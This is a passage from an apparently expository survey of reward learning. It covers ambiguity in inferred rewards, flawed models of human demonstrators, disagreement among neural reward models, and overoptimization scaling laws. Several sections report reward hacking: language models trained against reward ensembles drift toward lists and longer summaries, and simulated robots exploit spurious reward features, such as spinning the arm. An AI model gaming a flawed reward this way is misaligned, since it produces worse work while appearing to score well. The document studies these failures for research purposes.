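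Starting at zero therefore builds in a normative assumption that most consistent annotators are reliable. This is often plausible, but raters who share a misconception could form the majority. A few comparisons from someone the developer trusts would determine the sign without this assumption. In neural reward models, pretraining also sets the starting point, though the influence of pretraining is much harder to describe.

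### Choosing for the worst case

A learner doesn't have to bet on one compatible reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever loses least in the worst case. If L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x when the true reward is r, the learner picks the x that minimises

max L(r, x) over all compatible rewards r.

The engineer can also use this value to see how bad the result could be. If the value is too high, the data are not informative enough for the purpose.

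Suppose the data are compatible with two rewards over three actions. The first reward gives the actions 1, 0 and 0, and the second gives them 0.9, 1 and 0. The best action differs between the two rewards, so the ambiguity is harmful under the all-or-nothing standard. But the first action loses at most 0.1 under either reward. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that an even mixture of the first two actions would be better still, but this is a mistake because the mixture loses 0.5 if the first reward is true. The best mixture takes the first action 91 percent of the time and loses about 0.09 under either reward.

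Picking the more probable reward can be the wrong decision even for someone who trusts their probabilities. If the second reward has probability 0.9, a learner that returns it takes the second action and loses 0.1 on average, while the first action would lose only 0.09. By returning a single reward, the learner discards the information that wrongly taking the second action loses ten times as much as wrongly taking the first. Bayesian methods that minimise the average loss over all compatible rewards avoid this problem, but they need a prior.

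Lazzati and Metelli built an algorithm, Rob-ReL, that uses reward learning to estimate how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences that the compatible rewards allow and returns the midpoint. In their example, a simulated person called Alice assigns values to three kinds of object on a road, and the learner has six pieces of feedback from her. The task is to estimate how strongly she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The compatible rewards put the difference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback doesn't establish which policy she prefers. Rob-ReL returns 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary compatible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference is 0.39.

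Given enough samples, Rob-ReL's error exceeds the unavoidable worst case by at most ε. The number of samples needed grows with 1/(ε²ξ²), where ξ is the margin by which some reward satisfies all the feedback. If the learner assumes that a demonstrator is exactly optimal, no reward can satisfy that constraint with a positive margin, because no policy does better than the best one. The guarantee therefore covers demonstrations only if the learner allows for some suboptimality.

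When the goal is to return a reward, the choice with the best worst case may lie outside the compatible set. In the example with three actions, the average of the two rewards assigns the actions 0.95, 0.5 and 0. This average matches neither candidate, but the action it recommends is nearly right for both. Most reward-learning algorithms search for a reward that fits the data, so they would never return this one.

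When the engineer knows something about how likely each reward is, caution can lead to more regret on average than trusting the likelier one. On the dry floor, walking up forever earns 0 under both R₁ and R₂, so its regret is 10 in either case. Trusting R₁ leads to a regret of 20 if R₂ is the true reward. But if R₁ has probability 0.9, the average regret of trusting it is 2.

The worst case also depends on which rewards the learner considers possible. Lazzati and Metelli assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Without a limit like this, the company with the hillier bus route would have to guard against compatible rewards with values in the hundreds or millions, and its worst-case regret would have no upper bound.

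## Experiments with simulated and human demonstrators

Researchers use experiments to measure how much harm a wrong model of people usually does, which engineers can't learn from worst-case guarantees. They need to know the demonstrator's true reward, so most of them simulate the demonstrator. They give a program a reward and a flaw, such as short-sightedness, let a learner infer the reward from the program's behaviour, and compare the inferred reward with the true one.

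Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why it is hard to use real demonstrators instead of simulated ones. People have many biases at once, and experimenters cannot assign someone just one. Experimenters also have no direct access to a person's true reward. If they ask about it, interpreting the answer requires assumptions about the biases they want to study.

### Small errors in the model

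Hong and colleagues tested their bound on the damage from a wrong model in three 8-by-4 gridworlds. An agent can earn an unknown reward θ by reaching a goal, or a reward of 1 by stopping at a waypoint. If it enters lava, it gets trapped and earns nothing. Each move has a 30 percent chance of taking the agent in a direction it didn't choose. The true value of θ is 3, and the learner considers 64 values between 1 and 4.

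Some of the simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping, so they headed for the goal too readily. A learner that assumes they know the risk tends to overestimate how much they value the goal. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint, which makes the goal look less valuable than it is. In all three gridworlds, small flaws caused small errors in θ. The error grew smoothly but less than proportionally with the gap between the real and assumed policies, as the bound allows.

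In these tests, Hong and colleagues calculated exactly how often each demonstrator would visit each square instead of sampling, so they tested a wrong model under infinite data. The reward had only one parameter, which rules out the potential shaping and successor redistribution behind Skalse and Abate's negative results. The learner's estimate could never be more than 2 away from the truth. They took the flaws from psychology and did not search for the most harmful ones, so the results describe typical damage in a simple problem.

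The researchers did use samples in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. For each test, they drew ten datasets of 10,000 observations. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, which differed across the three settings. Some demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways and fell short of the pad, as if they were aiming for a nearer one. Others had completed only part of their training. The error in the inferred position of the pad again grew smoothly with the error in the model of the demonstrator.

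The partly trained demonstrators did not improve while the learner watched them, so they are a poor stand-in for a person who is learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that earlier research on uncertain or suboptimal people also treats each person's policy as fixed.

### Demonstrators in a different environment

In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied a learner whose environment differs from the demonstrator's, such as a self-driving car that learns from recordings of another kind of car. The standard maximum-entropy method looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the demonstrator did. In a different environment, this can lead the learner to copy visits to states that the demonstrator reached only by accident.

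In one of their examples, an agent makes a single choice and then earns either +1 or −1 in every later period. The demonstrator chooses correctly but slips into the bad state, say, 2 percent of the time. The learner's environment has no slips, but the learner chooses the bad state 2 percent of the time to match the demonstrator's record. With a discount factor of 0.9, it earns 8.64 on average instead of 9. The loss is proportional to the slip rate, so a rate of 20 percent would lower the learner's total by 3.6.

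Their alternative trains the learner against an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. The opponent's moves then account for the visits to the bad state, so the learner can always choose the good one.

Viano and colleagues compared the two methods in four gridworlds and in an "objectworld", where the reward depends on the distance to coloured objects. The demonstrator's moves sent it to a random square up to 20 percent of the time, and the learner's moves did so up to 10 percent of the time. As the gap between these rates grew, learners trained with the standard method earned less reward. Those trained with the robust method stayed close to the performance of an agent that knew the true reward, though they sometimes did slightly worse than the standard learners when the gap was small. The main comparison used the opponent strength that worked best.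 To choose that strength in advance, an engineer would need a rough idea of the demonstrator's environment.

These experiments also used exact visit frequencies, so the errors come from the mismatch rather than from sampling. The errors are much milder than in Skalse and Abate's worst case, partly because Viano and colleagues let the reward depend only on the current state, which rules out successor redistribution. They also evaluated the policy that reproduces the demonstrator's visits rather than the best policy for an arbitrary compatible reward.

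### A short-sighted driver

Chan and colleagues found that an irrational demonstrator can be better to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the learner knows how the demonstrator is irrational. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including random errors, optimism, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness.

In one task, a driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling. The learner has to infer which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight is. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead does the same at low weights, but at high weights overtakes by going off the road. The short-sighted driver's behaviour therefore says something about the reward, while the far-sighted driver's says almost nothing:

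| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability the learner gives the true weight | Similarity of learnt and true rewards | Return from the learnt reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 94% |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 98% |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 86% |

The second column comes from a method that gives each of the four weights a probability, so 25 percent is no better than guessing. The last two columns come from another method, which returns a single reward. A similarity of 1 means the learnt reward is proportional to the true one, and a return of 100 percent is the best possible. Chan and colleagues started this method at the true reward, an advantage no real learner has. The method's return was highest in the second row, although its learnt reward was more accurate in the first.

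The bus engine shows the same effect. Suppose the company knows that a replacement costs either 0.2 or 0.5. A manager with a discount factor of 0.9 replaces high-mileage engines at either cost, so the log doesn't reveal the cost. A manager with a discount factor of 0.5 replaces them only if the cost is below about 0.33, so the company can infer the cost from the log. But the company has to know how short-sighted the manager is. If it didn't have the two candidate costs, assumed a discount factor of 0.9, and saw the manager keep high-mileage engines, it would conclude that a replacement costs more than 1.11 and never replace an engine. If the true cost is 0.5, its regret is 1.89.

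Chan and colleagues found the same benefit in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards. When the learner knew the demonstrator's flaw and saw 30 steps of behaviour, every kind of irrationality except loss aversion was, at its best level of severity, more informative than rationality. Optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, were the most informative. Extreme levels of a flaw often made the reward harder to infer.

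They then gave the learner the wrong model, which assumed that every demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational. Its inferences became so poor that it would sometimes have done better by ignoring the data. Using the wrong model affected the inferences far more than which flaw the demonstrator had. In a small gridworld, for example, a demonstrator who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

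This sounds much worse than the result of Hong and colleagues partly because the flaws were often larger and the measure of error was different. Chan and colleagues used log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the true reward, which can be high even when regret is low. With 64 equally likely rewards, a learner that ignores the data has a log loss of 4.2. A learner that becomes confident in another reward and gives the true one a probability of 0.1 percent has a log loss of 6.9, even if both rewards lead to the same best policy.

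The two studies agree on small errors. In many cases, a learner given the demonstrator's kind of flaw but not its exact severity did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

### Options the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about what the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice a cheaper one. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both, it will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

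Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four gridworlds, each 20 squares by 20, where the agent loses reward for touching lava and for every step it takes. The demonstrator chose the best path from a limited list, and the robot inferred the reward using a different list. For each kind of mistake, they drew six random pairs of lists in each gridworld. They measured regret against a robot that knew the right list, so it can be negative:

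| The robot's list, compared with the real one | Was the best path on the real list? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some paths missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Some paths missing, some added | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't matter. The average in the last row is high because of a few very large regrets, one of which, at 24.7, accounts for about half of that average. These large regrets happen when the person's choice is the worst path on the robot's list. Suppose a person can choose only between two bad paths and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list leaves out the other bad path and adds several shorter, safer ones, the robot concludes that the person wants to touch lava and take as long as possible.

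Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot too long a list of the options the person considered, since the person's choice is then unlikely to be the worst on it. This reduces the risk of disaster but doesn't remove the error. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, while the robot's list also contained a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The list was too long, as recommended, and the regret was still 0.67.

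The averages also depend on how the researchers drew the lists. The researchers prove that if the person would make the same choice from either list, and swapping the two lists gives an equally likely case, the expected regret is zero, because every harmful mistake has an equally likely helpful counterpart. Real mistakes are probably less balanced. For example, a designer who forgets that people overlook things will usually make the list too long.

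### Learning the flaw from data

A learner could try to infer people's biases instead of guessing them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, therefore tried two extra assumptions: that the learner knows the true reward in some tasks, or that demonstrators are close to optimal.

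The experiments used random 14-by-14 gridworlds in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. The demonstrators were of six kinds, from optimal to short-sighted and overconfident, with a noisy version of each. The learner modelled the demonstrator's planning with a neural network. In one method, it trained this network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In another, it knew no rewards, so it started with a network that imitated optimal planning and then adjusted the network and its estimates of the rewards together.

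The table gives the true return from planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the best possible:

| How the learner models planning | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| No known rewards, starting from optimal planning | 87% | 86% |
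| No known rewards, random start | 3% | 3% |
| Near-optimal planning, computed exactly | 96% | 48% |

Both learning methods did better on average than either fixed assumption. But for every demonstrator without noise, an exact calculation that ignored the demonstrator's bias beat the network trained with known rewards. For the overconfident demonstrator, the exact calculation achieved 98 percent and the network 82 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy reduced performance more than learning the bias improved it. However, the exact calculation achieved only 9 percent when the demonstrator was optimal apart from random errors.

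A wrong assumption about bias did little harm here partly because the test was easy. If a demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, a learner can find that square without understanding the route, then earn nearly the full return by planning a new route to it. The learner also planned in the same gridworld it had observed, so the test could not reveal errors that appear only in a new environment.

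The learner with a random start earned almost no reward but predicted behaviour better than the learner that started from optimal planning. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72 percent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64 percent for the other learner. It had learned a planner and a reward that together reproduced the behaviour, but the reward represented the wrong goals.

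Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) later revised the pessimistic part of this result in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They reran the benchmark with a network that maps behaviour directly to rewards, without a model of planning, and trained it on 5,000 examples with known rewards. It came close to the maximum return for all twelve kinds of demonstrator, and equalled or beat the earlier method on each. The limit that Shah and colleagues ran into therefore came from their planning network.

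Schwarzer and colleagues also trained their method on simulated robot arms, with up to 1,280 tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task. In one test, the demonstrating arm circled the mirror image of the place it was supposed to reach. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered on average 93 percent of the distance to the true goal, compared with 96 percent for one trained on the true reward. Robots trained with standard imitation methods moved away from the goal. The method had learned from the known rewards how this demonstrator's behaviour relates to its goals.

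The method needs plenty of labelled data. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task, the figure fell from 93 to 50 percent. When the labels didn't cover all the states a robot might explore, the robot sometimes found states where the learnt reward was too high. The method also assumes that new demonstrators behave like those in the training data. For real people, someone would have to supply the known rewards.

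Even a learner that knows the reward may struggle to identify a bias. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who ignore some objects on the road to save mental effort. They gave the learner the reward and 125 journeys by each driver, and asked it to estimate each driver's biases. It was good at estimating a tendency to ignore traffic cones, but not a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car lowers the reward so much that even drivers with this tendency usually paid attention to parked cars, which made the tendency hard to detect from their behaviour.

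### Data from people

Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people and trained a network to imitate their pooled play. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways to reach an off-centre pad. The researchers treated the network as the true demonstrator and gave the learner a series of models of it, each mixing the network's policy with a near-optimal one. As the network's share of the mix rose, the error in the inferred pad position fell, and there was no sign that a small modelling error caused a large mistake.

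This is evidence that the smooth relationship isn't limited to textbook biases. But every model in the series lay on a direct path to the right answer, and researchers trying to improve a model of people have no such path to follow. The network also averaged over ten players, and its differences from the actual players did not count as errors.

The test was possible because the game fixed the position of the pad. Experimenters can also fix a person's goal with instructions and payments. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) told 60 online participants where the reward was in a small grid and had them move through it. Some earned a bonus for reaching the reward, while others earned one if a partner who saw only their moves could find it. The paper's model predicts that people may walk in loops to draw attention to the right square. A learner that assumed they were only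 trying to reach the square could misread the loops. The right demonstrator model therefore depends on whether people know that someone is learning from them, even when the goal is known.

Outside such tasks, researchers usually have to judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analyses 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The standard method used for comparison assumes that people plan indefinitely far ahead. The new method combines several planners that look different distances ahead, weighted according to the situation. In road layouts and traffic scenarios held back from training, the new method correctly predicted 65 percent of pedestrians' actions and 72 percent of drivers' actions, compared with 55 and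 63 percent for the standard method.

The reward it learnt was nevertheless consistent with the one from the standard method. This would fit the view that moderate errors in the model do little damage to the reward, but it can't confirm that view, because nobody knows what the participants wanted. Both games had a score, but a player may also want to finish the session quickly or avoid near misses that don't affect the score. Both methods could therefore have made the same error. The better predictions don't show that the reward is correct either, since in the gridworlds of Shah and colleagues the learner that predicted behaviour best recovered almost none of the reward.

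## Experiments on neural reward models trained from the same preferences

Two neural reward models trained on the same comparisons usually produce different rewards. Both learn from the same sample and the same human mistakes, so the difference has to come from the learner. One source is the random seed, which sets the initial values of new parameters and the order of the examples. Another is the starting network, the language model that a developer turns into a reward model. Researchers can observe inductive bias directly by changing one of these and keeping everything else fixed.

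The theorems on inductive bias show that no rule for choosing among compatible rewards succeeds for every true reward, but they don't predict which reward a particular network will learn. Retraining the network on the same preferences can help answer that, but it only reveals biases that differ between runs. If every run learns the same reward that the preferences don't justify, the reward models will agree and comparing them won't reveal the bias.

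### Why two reward models disagree

Suppose a reward model has just two weights, a for correctness and b for length. Every training pair contains a correct response and an incorrect one, and the correct response is always longer by one unit. If people prefer the correct response 88 percent of the time, any weights with a + b = 2 fit perfectly. Training changes both weights by the same amount, because the two features always occur together, so a − b keeps its starting value:

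| Starting weights (a, b) | Trained weights (a, b) | Predicted preference for a short correct response over a long incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (2, 0) | 88% |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 50% |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | 12% |

The three models are equally accurate on held-out pairs of the same kind, but they disagree about short correct responses. In a real project, this disagreement could have any of three explanations.

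The developer may have too little data, in which case the disagreement shrinks as they collect more of the same data. If the correct response is the shorter one in 1 percent of pairs, 1,000 comparisons contain only about ten such pairs, but 100,000 contain about a thousand, which is plenty to determine a − b.

The data may also never cover the responses on which the reward models disagree. If the correct response is longer in every pair, more pairs of the same kind don't help determine whether people prefer correctness or length, but asking people to compare short correct responses with long incorrect ones could.

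Finally, some ambiguity would remain even if people compared every response with every other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the only unknown would be a constant added to the rewards for each prompt, which doesn't affect how responses to that prompt rank. The ambiguity is more serious if the developer wants to know why people chose as they did. Xing's analysis of attention implies that comparisons can't show whether raters value length or pick long responses out of habit.

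When two reward models rank the same pair of responses in opposite orders, the disagreement comes from too little data or missing coverage, not from the last problem above. If enough people compared that pair, their choices would show which model predicts them better. Inconsistent preferences alone don't explain the disagreement either. They make the best Bradley–Terry fit depend on which pairs people compare, but both runs use the same pairs.

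### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran an early large experiment of this type in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times with different seeds, which determined the initial parameters and which part of a large text collection the model read. They then trained each of these models into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task. They did this at three model sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters.

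Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit post summaries and the other of assistant replies. On held-out comparisons, the 25 largest models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy for summaries and 69.2 percent for replies. The standard deviations were only 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points, so the models were nearly indistinguishable by held-out accuracy, the usual test.

The researchers then used the models for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. They asked how much better the pick was than an average response, according to the model that picked it and according to the others:

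| Largest models | Summaries, best of 64 | Replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain according to the model that picked | 2.21 | 1.71 |
| Gain according to models with the same pretraining seed | 1.96 | 1.51 |
| Gain according to models with other pretraining seeds | 1.68 | 1.38 |
| Same pick, same pretraining seed | 43% | 47% |
| Same pick, different pretraining seeds | 26% | 35% |

The last two rows overstate the disagreement, because several of the 64 summaries may be almost equally good. The gains are more informative. For summaries, about a quarter of the gain disappears when models with other pretraining seeds do the scoring. Some loss is inevitable, since picking the highest of many noisy scores favours responses whose scores are too high by chance. But the loss is larger when the pretraining seeds differ, even though all the models learned from the same preferences. Larger models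 didn't solve the problem. The share of the gain lost was 20 percent at the smallest size, 26 percent at the middle one and 24 percent at the largest.

Eisenstein and colleagues had removed most of the harmless ambiguity beforehand, with a small penalty that kept the two scores in each training pair centred on zero. They didn't vary the number of comparisons or ask people about the disputed responses, so the experiment can't separate the effects of too little data from those of missing coverage. The reinforcement learning results hint at missing coverage, since the reward models agreed less and less on how to rank the language model's summaries as training moved them away from the original ones.

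### Averaging the models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five models and measured how often the chosen response beat an ordinary one, according to a larger T5 reward model:

| Reward used to choose | Summaries, best of 64 | Replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Average of five, same pretraining seed | 87.3% | 80.5% |
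| Average of five, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The ensembles also reduced reward hacking, in which a language model exploits errors in the reward model and gets higher scores for worse responses. Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single small reward model, weakening this penalty lowered the judge's rating of the responses from 1.43 to −0.35. With the average of five reward models pretrained from different random seeds, the rating fell from 1.75 to 1.22. The judge was trained on the same preferences as the reward models, so it may have shared their errors. PaLM 2, a judge that was not trained on those preferences, detected more reward hacking.

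Some hacks survived because all five models rewarded them, so disagreement between the models would not have revealed them. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's replies were lists, compared with 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. On the third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

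*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains the pattern. It proves that training against an ensemble of n models approaches the result of training against their average reward, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. Using 500 models instead of five would make the error from independent mistakes ten times smaller, but it would not reduce a mistake that all the models share.

Later experiments had similar results. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of language models judged solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy first improved, then fell while the reward from the group kept rising, because most of the judges endorsed the same flawed patterns of reasoning. The problems have known answers, so the judges were definitely wrong. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reviews the wider literature and concludes that ensembles and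 averaged model weights make rewards more robust but leave blind spots that training can exploit.

Another approach, from *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), is to make the language model more cautious about responses on which reward models disagree. Ten reward models trained with identical settings on the same data gave widely varying scores to a single answer about the creators of Superman. Some of this spread may be harmless, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change which answers it prefers. In a simulation with three options, the method reduced the chance of doing worse than a random choice from 39 percent to 0.15 percent. But the simulation assumes that errors are independent and average to zero. If all ten models overrate lists by the same amount, that error creates no disagreement, so the method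 doesn't correct for it.

### Spurious features

To identify a mistake that all the reward models share, researchers need to know the true reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used three simulated robot tasks with known rewards and a program that labelled the comparisons. A neural network learned a reward from 52,326 comparisons, and a robot then trained on that reward:

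| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with the learnt reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The robots behaved badly at least partly because the learnt reward was higher for bad behaviour. In the reaching task, it gave a score of 45.0 to the bad policy, which spun the robot's arm instead of reaching, and 3.4 to the good one.

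In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the patient's mouth from the front. During such an approach, the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position fall together. Behind the head, the signed difference is negative and keeps falling as the distance grows. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. This is a clear case of missing coverage, since the recordings included little data from the region where the two quantities differ.

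The training data also covered less behaviour than the 52,326 comparisons might suggest. That is exactly the number of pairs among 324 recordings, so the researchers probably compared every recording with every other. More pairs from the same recordings would not have added information about what happens behind the head.

In the reaching task, arm speed had a slight correlation with reward in the training data, and the robot exploited it by spinning far faster than in any recording. When Tien and colleagues removed speed and other irrelevant inputs, the robot did much better and test accuracy rose slightly. The comparisons therefore contained some evidence against these features, and more data of the same kind might have helped. In the scratching task, neither more data nor a larger network was enough. Performance improved with an extra input indicating whether the robot had just scratched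 successfully, a feature the network had failed to construct from the simpler inputs.

Test accuracy predicted behaviour poorly throughout. With noisy labels, some reward models with 99.5 percent validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 percent. Removing information about the food from the reward model's inputs reduced the feeding robot's success from 97 to 4 percent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food. More comparisons can't fix that, since a model without this information has to give a full spoon and an empty one the same score.

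Reward models for language have similar faults. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites evidence that these models reward keywords, flattery and length regardless of quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports persistent biases in five recent reward models, three of which share a training pipeline but started from different networks. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but favour gender and occupational ones, and that a model's benchmark rank doesn't predict either of these biases.

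### How optimisation magnifies errors

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses and still give very high scores to a few bad ones, which optimisation then finds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used the gold model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

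Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors take over. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the entire gain has gone. The researchers chose the formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the version for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

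Random noise in the scores would not usually cause such a decline. Suppose the true reward and the noise are independent, normally distributed around zero, and equally variable. A response with a score of 4 then has a true reward of 2 on average, and one with a score of 6 has a true reward of 3. The true reward is lower than the score in both cases, but it still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the training data, which is a problem of missing coverage. This inference is not certain, because noise can also do harm if it is much larger for some responses than for others, as in the three-option simulation by Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan.

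More data also helped. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved gold reward, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once did not.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far more comparisons can take a developer. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the policy's divergence from the original is at most K and there are M comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

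σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log N). With p = 1 and no limit on K, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the bound from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

The test used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 99.0 percent for log M, which also grows very slowly. The pattern persisted when added noise changed a third of the labels.

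This experiment varies the amount of data but doesn't separate the effect of too little data from that of missing coverage. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. The theory doesn't separate the two effects either, because its learner has no information about responses that nobody compared, whereas a neural network generalises from similar responses.

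In both studies the gold model defines the true reward and supplies the labels, so there is no gap between what people choose and what they would want on reflection. Gao and colleagues list that gap as another source of over-optimisation that their experiment leaves out.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

Reward models trained with different seeds differ at random, but changing the starting network can shift them in a consistent direction. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, audited ten leading reward models from RewardBench, a public benchmark. Six started from versions of Meta's Llama and four from Google's Gemma.

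The researchers used 54 variations of a question. Half were like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked for the worst thing. Each reward model scored a large set of one-word answers, which psychologists had sorted into categories including agency (words about individual goals, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends").

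For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. The averages for the two groups differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the values were normally distributed, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61 percent of the time.

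The preference is relative, since even for the Llama-based models, the ten highest-scoring answers included more communion words than agency words, on average 3.67 and 2.33. For the Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

Christian and colleagues also tested words related to five moral values. With positive questions, which asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words related to authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words related to care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed with negative questions, which asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher with both kinds of question, which suggests that the models may favour certain words regardless of the question.

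The audit alone can't show that the starting network caused the differences, because the models also differed in size, training data and training method. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

The researchers therefore examined the language models before they were trained as reward models. Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency words higher by probability than Gemma 2 2B did, Gemma ranked communion words higher, and negative questions again reversed the pattern. This was true of both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions, so the difference predates instruction training.

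They also calculated which reward would turn one language model into the other. When a developer trains a model with probabilities p on a reward r, with a penalty for moving away from p, the best new probabilities q are proportional to p exp(βr). The reward r is therefore log q − log p, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. This difference can be huge for nonsense words that neither model would write, so the researchers multiplied it by the average of p and q. When they compared Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 possible answers, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

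### Does more preference data remove the bias?

To isolate the starting network, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical comparisons and settings. They used one data set of about 77,000 comparisons, called Skywork, and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 from another, called Unified Feedback. In an extension, they added a model from Alibaba's Qwen family:

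| Preference data | Gap between Llama and Gemma | Gap between Llama and Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 77,000 pairs | Narrows early in training, then stays open | Doesn't narrow, and may widen |
| Unified Feedback, 13,000 to 53,000 pairs | Remains, but smaller with more data | Remains |
| Unified Feedback, 106,000 pairs | Largely overcome | Remains |

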